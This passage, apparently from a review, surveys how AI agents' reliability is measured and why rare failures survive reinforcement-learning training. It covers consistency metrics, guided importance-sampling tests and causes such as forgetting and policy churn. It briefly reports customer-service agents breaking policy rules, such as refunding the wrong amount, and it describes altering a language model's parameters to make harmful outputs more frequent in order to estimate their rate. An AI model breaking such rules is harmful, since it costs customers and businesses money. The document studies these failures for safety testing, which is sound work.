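With the new model, the observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes must be due to chance, since each rate comes from only 20 runs, and only 164 of the changes were statistically significant when Milletarì and Kundu tested each task separately. A company switching to the new model would still want to check the tasks it cares about, because a higher average doesn't guarantee that each of them improved.

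One model trained on tasks much like the test tasks is limited evidence about reinforcement learning in general. But it shows that optimising the average success rate can improve consistency, at least when the model solves many tasks only some of the time.

### A profile with twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues measure more than success and failure. They divide reliability into four components (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and use twelve measures to assess them. Their general-assistance tasks are the 165 validation questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. Their customer-service tasks come from τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

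The consistency measures cover the outcome, the actions taken and the resources used. An agent might succeed every time at adding a check to a login form but edit different files in a different order on each run, which makes its work harder to review. It might spend fifty times as much on one attempt as on another. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but varied the order. Their costs varied a great deal, especially on GAIA.

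Predictability concerns whether an agent can judge its own work. After each task, the agent states how confident it is that it succeeded. Calibration compares this confidence with the actual success rate, while discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about its successes than about its failures. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which results to check. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but on GAIA their discrimination has not improved and in some cases is worse.

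The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. It has risen much less than accuracy, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks may allow more ways to fail, but they acknowledge that differences in difficulty or testing procedure could be responsible.

### Does consistent failure count as reliability?

An obvious objection is that an agent can get a perfect consistency score by always failing. Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

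(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes give a score of 1, and so do five failures. Four successes or one success give 0.36, and three or two give 0.04. The steady agent above would score 1 and the erratic agent about 0.36 with enough runs, which is the difference that the formula should detect. But an agent that failed all ten tasks every time would also score 1.

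The other measures in the profile can also be high when accuracy is low. Robustness is accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by normal accuracy, and predictability depends on whether the agent's confidence matches its results. An agent could get a perfect overall score while solving only one task in a hundred, if it always solved that task by the same steps, even under disturbance, and correctly reported that it had failed the others.

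Rabanser and colleagues reply that the scores are meant to complement accuracy. They argue that when two agents are equally accurate, one that always fails on the same tasks is easier to debug and safer to deploy than one that fails on different tasks from run to run.

This reply is convincing for agents with the same accuracy, but the finding of small reliability gains comes from comparing models whose accuracy differs widely. If an old model always fails a task and its successor solves it in three runs out of five, most users would call that progress, but outcome consistency on the task falls from 1 to 0.04. Consistency may therefore seem to have improved little partly because newer models sometimes solve tasks that older ones never solved. The same effect could help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that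 larger models have more ways of solving a task.

A fairer comparison over time would count only consistent success. Pass^k does this, since a task that the agent always fails adds nothing to the score. But pass^k also rises with accuracy, so it can't show whether a newer model is more consistent or only more accurate. The chance that an agent will keep solving a task it has just solved comes closer to measuring consistency alone. It has to be reported with the average success rate, though, because an agent that always solves one task and never solves any other would score 100 percent.

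### Averages of harm

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score and recommend treating it as a hard requirement. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would score almost as well as one that is always safe. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

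Rabanser and colleagues' safety score is still an average. It is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1 percent of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4 percent. Rabanser and colleagues also give the number of violations at each level of severity, which distinguishes the two agents.

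The test is also too small to rule out serious violations. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts per model. Even if all the attempts were independent, a model with a 1 percent chance of a serious violation on each attempt would have a 27 percent chance of finishing the test without one.

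## Finding failures too rare for ordinary testing

An agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes will pass nearly any test of ordinary size. It has a 91 percent chance of completing 10,000 random episodes without a failure, and a tester would have to run about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained an agent that rarely failed. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a proper test from random starting points would have taken longer. They found the agent's failures much sooner by testing it mainly from starting points where it was likely to fail.

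The method can be used for two tasks, failure search and risk estimation. Failure search tries to find one failure in as few episodes as possible, usually so that the tester can study and fix it. Risk estimation measures the failure rate. Finding a single failure doesn't show how often the agent fails, since it might repeat that failure once in a hundred episodes or once in a billion. Estimating the rate also takes more episodes, because the test has to cover every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first.

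### A driver and a humanoid

Uesato and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drives a car around a track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, it controls a human-like body that has to stay standing, and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The tester can choose the shape of the track or the body's starting pose, but cannot control chance events after the start.

The humanoid's poses came from recordings of another agent, excluding every recording that ended in a fall. Each pose is therefore probably possible to hold, so a fall is probably the agent's fault, unlike many failures on Frozen Lake's slippery ice.

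The search also stays within the range of starting conditions that an ordinary test would use. By contrast, *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search that slightly changes the shapes of the objects a robot handles and exposes severe failures that standard tests miss. Those failures don't count towards the failure rate with the original objects.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

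To pick out dangerous starts, the tester needs a failure predictor, a program that estimates the probability of failure from each start. It is hard to train a network to do this by running the finished agent many times, because the network needs many examples of failure and the finished humanoid fails only once per 110,000 episodes. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*.

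Uesato and colleagues got around it by using earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. The procedure has four steps:

1. During training, record each episode's start, how far training had progressed, how much random exploration the agent was using, and whether it failed.
2. Discard the early part of training, when the agent fails very often. They kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the driver.
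3. Train a network to predict failure from the start, the training progress and the amount of exploration.
4. Set the last two inputs to the values for the agent under test, so that the prediction depends only on the start.

The data come free with training, and a prediction costs almost nothing compared with running an episode.

### Searching for one failure

To search for a failure, the program draws a batch of random starts, 1,000 for the driver or 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs the agent only from the start with the highest predicted chance of failure. If the agent succeeds, the program draws a new batch and tries again.

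Uesato and colleagues tested five agents on each task. The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure for the median agent, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Guided search | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

In the median case for the humanoid, random testing would take 77 hours to find a fall. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For the driver, the guided search cut the time from 2.7 hours to about 1 minute, plus 5 minutes of training.

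The predictor is good but far from perfect. If the start alone decides whether the humanoid falls, a batch of 10,000 random starts contains a bad one only about 9 percent of the time, so even a perfect predictor would need 11 or 12 episodes on average to find a fall. The learned predictor needed a median of 33. Larger batches help because they are more likely to contain a bad start. With 100,000 starts per batch, the median fell to 11 episodes, and with 1,000 it rose to 173.

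### Replaying failures from training

A tester with a training log could skip the predictor and rerun the agent from every starting condition where it failed during training. Uesato and colleagues tried this, beginning with the most recent failures of the least exploratory versions of the agent. On the humanoid, this method took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, about one-eleventh as many as random testing but about 300 times as many as the guided search.

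Replay can also fail altogether. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old failures recurred, so the search had to go back to random starts. The agent had learned to handle the poses that once made it fall, but it still fell from others. Replay was useless for the driver because its developers had trained it on unusually sharp turns. Fewer than 20 of the recorded failures came from tracks that could appear in the test, and the driver handled all of those.

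In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly training logs go out of date by rerunning three finished agents from starting points in their logs. The finished car-parking agent succeeded from about 60 percent of the starting points recorded as failures. For a humanoid, more than half of the finished agent's falls came from starting points recorded as successes, so replaying only the recorded failures would have missed those falls. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since Xu and colleagues ran each starting point only once.

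### Estimating the failure rate

If a tester deliberately chooses dangerous starts, the share of episodes that fail will be much higher than in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let P(x) be the probability of start x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the guided test. After n episodes, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ, with w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

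where cᵢ is 1 if episode i failed and 0 if it succeeded. A start that appears 50 times as often in the test as in ordinary use gets a weight of 1/50, so the two effects cancel. If f*(x) is the agent's true probability of failing from x, the average estimate over many tests is

Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f*(x) = Σ P(x) f*(x) = p

which is the true failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, however bad the predictor is. The only condition is that the test has some chance of including every start from which the agent can fail.

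Suppose a humanoid starts in an awkward pose 1 percent of the time and in an easy one otherwise. The tester uses awkward poses in half of the test runs.

| | Awkward pose | Easy pose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of starts in ordinary use | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of a fall | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of starts in the guided test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a fall | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |

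Suppose a humanoid starts 1% of its episodes in an awkward pose and falls in 1% of those, but falls in only one in a million of the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 guided episodes, it starts from an awkward pose about 500 times and falls about five times. Awkward poses are fifty times as common in this test as in ordinary episodes, so each of these falls is given a weight of 0.02. The estimated failure rate is then 5 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is about the true rate. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.005, fifty times too high. A random test of 1,000 episodes would include only about ten awkward poses and would usually show no falls. Random testing would need about 26 times as many episodes to be as precise as the guided test.

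The tester has to decide how strongly to favour dangerous starts. Uesato and colleagues proved that the most precise test samples each start in proportion to P(x) × √f*(x), which gives the half-and-half split in the example. Without the square root, the test would use awkward poses 99 percent of the time and produce more falls, but it would be no more precise than random testing. The few falls from easy poses would each have a weight of about 100, so the estimate would jump whenever one occurred.

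In practice, f* is unknown, so the program uses the predictor f instead. It draws an ordinary random start x, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise discards it and draws again. Each kept start has weight Z / √f(x), where Z is the average of √f over ordinary starts. The program can estimate Z by scoring many starts with f, without running the agent.

The predictor only determines which starting conditions are tested, and every failure counted in the estimate comes from a real run of the agent. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) describes a method for driving systems that also uses a learned model to predict the outcomes of scenarios nobody has run. This requires fewer test runs, but any errors in the model's predictions affect the result.

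Uesato and colleagues counted an estimate as good if it was within a factor of three of the true rate. For the humanoid, the guided test needed 15,000 episodes to produce a good estimate 95 percent of the time, and random testing needed about 510,000. For the driver, the guided test needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. These 34-fold and roughly 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for failure search because the test has to sample all the important failures, not just the ones that are easiest to find.

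They also compared 50 copies of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. By the end of the evaluation, random testing had found no failure in 36 of them, so it could not distinguish between those 36. Using the guided estimates, they could pick a copy that would last more than three times as long before failing. Choosing the final copy would have been a poor strategy, because reliability did not improve steadily during training. To check these results, Uesato and colleagues had to run each copy 160,000 times, which took 231 days of processor time, and two copies still never failed.

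### When weaker versions fail differently

The method relies on the assumption that earlier versions of the agent fail in ways related to the finished one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the probability of failure splits into two factors:

f*(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the start and h(θ) is the general weakness of version θ. If an early version falls 100 times as often as the finished agent from every start, its episodes contain 100 times as many falls, so a network can learn g that much faster. An error in h doesn't matter because it scales every prediction equally. This changes neither the order of the starts nor the relative chance of testing them, and Z adjusts the weights to match.

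Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. An agent may learn to recover from every awkward pose and develop a new fault in a pose that used to be safe. Failure search would then run its episodes from harmless starting poses and might do worse than random testing.

When a guided test is used to estimate risk, a fault that the predictor has missed usually makes the agent look safer than it is. Suppose that in the example above, one in every 1,000 easy poses is a trap that makes the humanoid fall half the time. The true failure rate is then about 6 in 10,000. But a guided test of 1,000 episodes includes only about 500 easy poses, and there is a 78 percent chance that no trap causes a fall. The estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, a sixth of the true rate. If one such fall does occur, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000, which is far too high. The estimate is still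 right on average, but most tests would underestimate the failure rate.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that importance sampling can underestimate the risk of a learned system without any sign of the error in the test results.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compares methods on a simulated pendulum that could fall to the left or to the right. One method, a version of the cross-entropy method, learned to produce falls in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 samples each, its estimates of the failure probability were on average 54 percent too low, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. Repeating the test would therefore have given similar results despite the error.

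Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered the failures well, because otherwise the estimates would have varied widely. They confirmed this for the humanoid with 20 million random episodes. That is strong evidence for the agents they tested, but running so many episodes is practical only in a fast simulator, and a tester who could run them wouldn't need the guided test.

They suggest running the random and guided estimators side by side. The tester uses the random estimate if random testing finds several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise. At worst, this doubles the number of episodes compared with random testing alone. Running both protects the tester from a useless predictor when failures are fairly common, but if random testing finds none, the tester still has to trust the guided estimate. The random episodes do provide an upper limit through the zero-failure bound.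 In the trap example, 1,000 random episodes without a fall would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent, a limit five times the actual rate.

Another safeguard is to make the predictor's estimates less extreme for unfamiliar starts. The humanoid's predictor compares a pose with the 32 most similar poses in the training log. If none is very similar, the prediction moves towards one half, so the test will probably include the pose. This doesn't help with a familiar pose that has become dangerous.

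Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, address a harder case, in which the predictor comes from a stand-in for the agent under test. They update the predictor as real results come in and always draw a fixed share of the tests from ordinary conditions. Every failure then has some chance of being found, and if that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10. But ordinary draws still find rare failures slowly. If they make up a tenth of the tests, they would take over a million test episodes on average to find a fault that occurs once in 110,000.

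### Better searches and better predictors

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduced Indago, a tool that also learns from the training log but improves the search. It starts from recorded failures and alters them step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. In tests on a parking car, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, Indago found 50 percent more failures than the batch sampling of Uesato and colleagues.

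Many failures can come from the same fault, so a developer may learn little from a high count. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, changed the search to look for failures that are likely and different from one another. Their search found, on average, up to 83 percent more unique failures than Indago in driving and up to 40 percent more in parking.

DreamTest, by Xu and colleagues, replaces the predictor with a world model, a network that predicts what happens next. Earlier predictors learn only from whether a start led to failure, but DreamTest also uses the log's record of every step. The network simulates several complete episodes from a new start and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. Scoring a start takes about a hundredth of a second, even with ten such networks.

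Each method proposed 50 starting points. The agent was run from all of them, and only failures that were not already in the training log counted.

| New failures in 50 episodes, on average | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with its best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best earlier predictor with its best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Random starts | under 1 | at most 4 | under 1 |

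The advantage over earlier predictors was statistically significant for parking and driving, but not for the humanoid. Imagining the episode made no clear difference for the humanoid, probably because its initial pose largely determines whether it falls. In driving, where a crash depends on how the car takes each bend, the predictions became much worse without the imagined episodes.

Counting only new failures also changed how the searches compared. In driving, a search that began from recorded failures produced about 37 failures in 50 episodes, but 33 of them exactly repeated known ones. Ranking a pool of random starts, much as Uesato and colleagues did, found three times as many new failures. In parking, a search from recorded failures worked best. Earlier comparisons that counted every failure, including repeats, may therefore have overstated the benefit of starting from known failures.

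From the starts in their training logs, the finished versions of these agents failed in 1.4 to 12.8 percent of episodes, more than a thousand times as often as the DeepMind humanoid. These results therefore don't show that the newer searches help with rarer failures, though they may well do so. DreamTest also doesn't estimate the failure rate, because Xu and colleagues trained it on a disproportionate number of failures and use its scores only to rank starts. A tester could still use the scores to choose starts for importance sampling, which doesn't need the scores to be accurate probabilities.

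A learned predictor may also work poorly outside its training conditions. The drone-testing method in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) came first in the 2024 and 2025 editions of a testing competition and second in 2026, but its predictions transferred poorly between missions with different flight paths.

### Failures that build up during the episode

Choosing the starting state doesn't help much if failures depend mainly on what happens later, such as a gust of wind or a faulty sensor reading. Delecki and colleagues therefore apply importance sampling at every time step. Their program learns which disturbances are most likely to lead to failure from the current state and samples them more often. An episode's importance weight is the product of the weights of its steps.

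The method was tested on four simulated systems that fail between 2 and 7 times in 100,000 episodes, including a car approaching a pedestrian and an automatic system that stops a fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. On the pendulum, the method learned to produce falls in both directions, and its estimates were 4 percent too low on average. Across the four systems, the average error was at most 6 percent.

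Their method needs a measure of how close each episode came to failure, which helps the program improve before it has seen many failures. Subset simulation, an older technique that *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes, typically needs one too. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one episode in ten comes within 5 metres of a collision, one in ten of those comes within 2 metres, and so on for five stages, the probability of a collision is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Uesato and colleagues didn't use methods of this kind because they recorded only whether the agent failed. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to solve this problem by learning a measure of closeness from data, for failures such as a chatbot breaking its safety rules.

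Much of the randomness in a language model's output comes from how it chooses words, so it may answer the same request differently each time and very occasionally write something harmful. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make harmful outputs more common by slightly changing the model's parameters. They then sample from the altered model and weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

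They tested this on over 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion. In the setting where they could best check the estimates, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. That figure includes the computation needed to alter the model. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

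Long outputs are harder because the weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each word or word fragment. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5 percent at each of 200 steps, always in the same direction, the weight reaches about 17,000, and a single sample can dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues tested only models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such small probabilities requires a huge number of samples. An agent that handles a customer's refund over dozens of messages and database changes would be a much harder test of the method.

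## Why training leaves rare failures behind

An agent can train for millions of steps and still fail once in 10,000 episodes. Some failures are unavoidable under any policy, such as many of those on Frozen Lake's ice, but training also leaves avoidable ones. Rare failures barely lower the average return. They seldom appear in the training data, and the network may lose what it learned from those that do. An update based on one situation can change what the agent does in another, and many policies choose some actions at random. Several of these causes can affect the same agent, so researchers have to remove them one at a time to see how much each matters.

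### A small loss in the average return

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1,000 for success and 0 for failure, and fails in one episode out of 10,000. Its average return is 999.9, so removing every failure would raise the average by only 0.1. A second agent that never fails but receives 999 per episode, because it moves more carefully, has a lower average return, so training will favour the first agent.

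A larger penalty can reverse this preference. If a failure scores −99,000 points instead of 0, failures lower the average by 0.0001 × (1,000 + 99,000) = 10 points. The careful agent gives up only 1 point per episode, so it now has the higher average.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how large the penalty for an accident has to be. If an accident has probability p and return −r, and every other episode has a return between −1 and 1, accidents lower the average return by about pr. This effect is negligible unless r is at least comparable to 1/p. To keep accidents below one in a billion episodes, the penalty must be far more than a billion.

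Such penalties make the return very noisy, because its variance is roughly pr². In the example with 1,000 points for success, the penalty of 99,000 raises the standard deviation of the return from 10 to 1,000. Measuring the average with a standard error of 1 point then takes a million episodes instead of 100. The penalty doesn't make the failure rate easier to measure, because it multiplies by the same factor both the effect of failures on the average and the noise they cause.

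A large penalty can also make the agent too cautious to do its job. Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for overtaking and −1 for staying behind, and each attempt to overtake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. If the penalty for an accident is above 19,999, the best policy is never to overtake.

Another approach is to maximise the return while keeping the expected cost of safety violations below a limit. This limit applies to an average, so it allows rare violations. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that the approach still leaves unsafe states too likely, and that balancing cost against return can make learning worse. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, calculate separate updates for efficiency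 and safety, then combine them in a way that reduces the conflict between them. They report near-zero violations in simulated multi-lane traffic.

Rare failures have only a small effect on the average reward, but that can't explain all of them. An average of 1,000 is still better than 999.9, so a perfect optimiser would remove any failure it could avoid without losing reward elsewhere. To test whether the reward is the cause, a researcher can make the penalty for failure so large that risking it always lowers the average. If the agent still fails, the failures have another cause.

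Saunders, Sastry and colleagues ran this test on the Atari game Pong in *Trial without Error* (2017). They counted a catastrophe whenever the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best return their agents achieved. The agent learned to avoid the bottom most of the time, but its rate of catastrophes seemed to settle at a low level above zero.

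They could not set such a penalty in Space Invaders, because the version of DQN they used there converts every reward to +1 or −1. In a program like this, a penalty of 1,000 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

### Few failures to learn from

An agent that fails with probability p per episode fails once every 1/p episodes on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this sets a minimum on how much experience any algorithm needs if it learns to avoid accidents only by maximising average return.

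A policy-gradient algorithm shows what happens in the meantime. After each episode, it changes the network's parameters in the direction

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where R is the return, b is a baseline such as the average return, and the sum points in the direction that makes the actions of that episode more likely. If success pays 1,000, failure pays 0 and the baseline is 999.9, each successful episode has a weight of +0.1 and each failure has a weight of −999.9. A failure therefore has a very large effect when it occurs.

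Suppose an agent fails about once in 10,000 episodes, and the program updates its network after every 1,000. About 90 percent of the updates will include no failure. Those updates slightly reinforce whatever the agent did, including any risky habits that happened to turn out well. In an update that does include a failure, failures are at least ten times as common as they are overall. Almost every update is therefore inaccurate, even though the updates are right on average. *“Curse of Rarity” for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) makes the same argument about driving, where near misses and crashes contain most of the useful information about safety but make up a tiny part of the data.

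Failures also become rarer as the agent improves. Suppose the agent learns enough from each failure to cut its failure rate by a tenth, so that seven failures roughly halve it. An agent that starts with a failure rate of 1 in 100 needs about 1,000 episodes to fail seven times, while one that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs about 100,000.

Saunders and colleagues found that catastrophes quickly became rare as an agent learned to play Pong. The rate fell from about one in 166 observations at first to about one in 100,000 after 200,000 frames. They needed 120 examples of catastrophes to train a separate safety program, and a person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation. The labelling took about four hours with the untrained agent, but would have taken 110 days with one that had already learned to avoid catastrophes.

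The scarcity of failures matters less if the agent can learn from similar situations. The DeepMind humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes had trained for fewer than 300,000, so it can't have reached that rate by learning from falls that rare. It must have applied what it learned from the many falls early in training, and perhaps from near falls, to poses it had not practised.

A researcher can isolate the effect of scarcity by supplying more failures without changing the task or the rewards, for example by starting more episodes in dangerous states. If the failure rate then drops in ordinary episodes, scarcity was at least part of the cause. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, so that they encounter many catastrophes early. This is practical in a simulator, but with a physical robot the failures would really happen.

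### Forgetting what was dangerous

A network can also lose a response it has already learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) explains how this can happen in DQN. The network estimates the return after each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN trains on transitions drawn from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience.

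Early in training, the agent often fails, so the buffer contains many failures and the network learns low estimates for the actions that led to them. The agent then avoids those actions, and new experience gradually replaces the old failures in the buffer. Once the failures are gone, no data keeps the estimates low. Later updates may raise them until the agent tries the dangerous action again, fails and has to relearn to avoid it. Keeping all past experience only slows this down, because failures become an ever smaller share of the data.

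A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update for one state can also change its output for others. An agent that stores a separate number for every state does not have this problem, since changing one entry leaves the others alone.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. The agent stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per step, plus some random noise. Its reward at each step equals its position, so it earns more near the top, but it falls off if it goes past 1. A perfect policy moves right when the agent is below some threshold and left when it is above. DQN quickly found a good policy, but after further training it always moved right. On the 200-step cart task, where a perfect policy never drops the pole, DQN settled into failing at a constant rate.

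Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that learns to recognise danger:

1. Whenever the agent fails, the program puts the last few states before the failure into a danger buffer. Earlier states from the episode go into a safe buffer.
2. The second network, called the fear model, trains on equal numbers of states from both buffers. It learns to estimate the probability F(s) that state s will soon lead to failure.
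3. When DQN updates its estimate for an action that led to state s′, the program subtracts λF(s′) from the target, where λ sets the strength of the fear.

Failures are infrequent enough that the danger buffer can keep all of them, so the fear model still trains on old dangerous states long after the agent has stopped visiting them.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Intrinsic fear also did far better than plain DQN at balancing a pole on a cart, but only when the warning came early enough. Lipton and colleagues first used a short warning period, and in the bad runs the fear model detected danger only in the last five steps, too late to keep the pole from falling. They then lengthened the period to 20 steps.

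The Atari results were mixed. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear lost fewer lives and scored higher than plain DQN. In Seaquest they scored higher but died about as often. In Freeway, the agent with intrinsic fear scored within the time allowed and plain DQN never did, which shows faster learning but is little evidence about forgetting.

Lipton and colleagues proved that fear reduces average reward only slightly if an optimal policy rarely enters dangerous states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy spends at most a share ε of its time in those states, the loss is at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1 percent, the loss is at most 0.005. In Adventure Seeker, however, λ was 40, so the bound is useless if the optimal policy spends more than 2.5 percent of its time in danger.

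These experiments don't prove that forgetting caused the failures. Intrinsic fear also changes the reward by penalising the agent before a failure happens, which could help even an agent that never forgets. Lipton and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, replaying catastrophic states more often than others. This should have helped if the only problem was that failures were scarce in the data or had dropped out of it, but the agents did no better than plain DQN.

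Saunders and colleagues tested for forgetting differently. They counted how often a Pong agent trained with A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm, tried to enter the forbidden zone. A separate program blocked these attempts, and the agent received a penalty. They then froze the network by setting the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to zero. They also compared sampling actions from the policy's probabilities with always taking the most probable action. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

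| | Still learning | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled actions | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

The rate fell only when the network stopped learning. Saunders and colleagues also found that the network's probability of taking a catastrophic action continued to vary between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3 after the agent had mastered Pong.

They conclude that this strongly suggests forgetting. The result shows that continued updates made the agent less safe, at least when it always took its most probable action. When it sampled its actions, the difference was only about twice its standard error. But freezing the network stops every effect of learning, so the experiment can't show whether the agent relapsed because catastrophes had dropped out of its data or because noisy updates kept disturbing the network. A better test would keep old catastrophes in every batch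 of training data. If the probability still occasionally rose to 0.3, missing data would not be the explanation.

Forgetting also affects an agent that no longer learns, because its behavior depends on when it was frozen. A Pong network frozen when the probability is 0.3 keeps the fault, but its average score could be as good as that of a safe copy frozen at 10⁻⁹ in the same training run. A developer therefore has to test the exact copy that people will use.

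### Updates that change behaviour elsewhere

Each update uses a small batch of experience, but it changes parameters that affect the agent's behaviour in every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as the resulting changes in a network's output for states that were not in the batch. Changes in the estimated values alter the policy, which then affects the next estimates.

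In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often updating a network changes which action has the highest estimated value. For DQN on Atari games, a single update using only 32 transitions changed the top action in about 10 percent of states. The researchers had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a change that large would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Even late in training on Pong, when the agent could hardly play better, each update changed the top action in about 5 percent of states.

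To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues continued training a well-trained agent while holding parts of the process fixed. Churn stayed high when the data no longer changed with the policy, and when the network learned from actual returns instead of its own changing estimates. It dropped sharply when they let only a linear function learn in place of the deep network. They conclude that the most likely cause is a combination of noisy updates and a network in which any update can affect all states.

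Behaviour in states outside the batch can therefore change even when failures are still in the data. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) found a similar instability in behaviour cloning, where a network learns to copy recorded actions and doesn't collect its own data. The return fluctuated enormously from one update to the next, and good and bad policies lay very close together along the directions of the updates.

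Most churn is probably harmless. When the ball in Pong is far away, moving the paddle up or down may make no difference, so the agent can keep switching between them and still win. A churn rate of 10 percent therefore doesn't mean that 10 percent of updates cause a failure. Churn can even be useful, because it makes the agent try different actions. Schaul and colleagues switched off DQN's random exploration and found that it still learned well in many games. When they also removed most of the churn from its behaviour, performance often collapsed.

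Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, directly measured how a single update changes a policy's return. They took 600 policies from training runs on simulated robots. For each policy, they made 1,000 versions, each by applying one update to the original policy with different data, and ran every version from the same start. The physics and the policies were deterministic, so any difference in return came from the update.

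For some policies, roughly one update in ten cut the return to less than half its usual value. With a failing version, the robot typically walked almost exactly as it did with a successful one until it made a sudden misstep and then fell or got stuck. Policies with the same average return differed greatly in how often this happened.

This explains how a single training step can turn a good policy into a bad one. It is weaker evidence about agents that have stopped learning, because a policy that could start falling after one more update may never fall if its parameters stay fixed. Rahn and colleagues suggest that such policies may also perform badly when the environment changes slightly, but their main experiment changed only the policies' parameters.

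Their remedy is to check each update before accepting it. The program applies the update, makes many further trial updates from the new policy and runs the resulting policies. It then calculates the CVaR of those returns and does the same for the old policy. If the new policy's CVaR is too low by comparison, the program undoes the update. After only 40 update steps, large drops had become less common than with ordinary training, but the method needs many extra episodes for every update.

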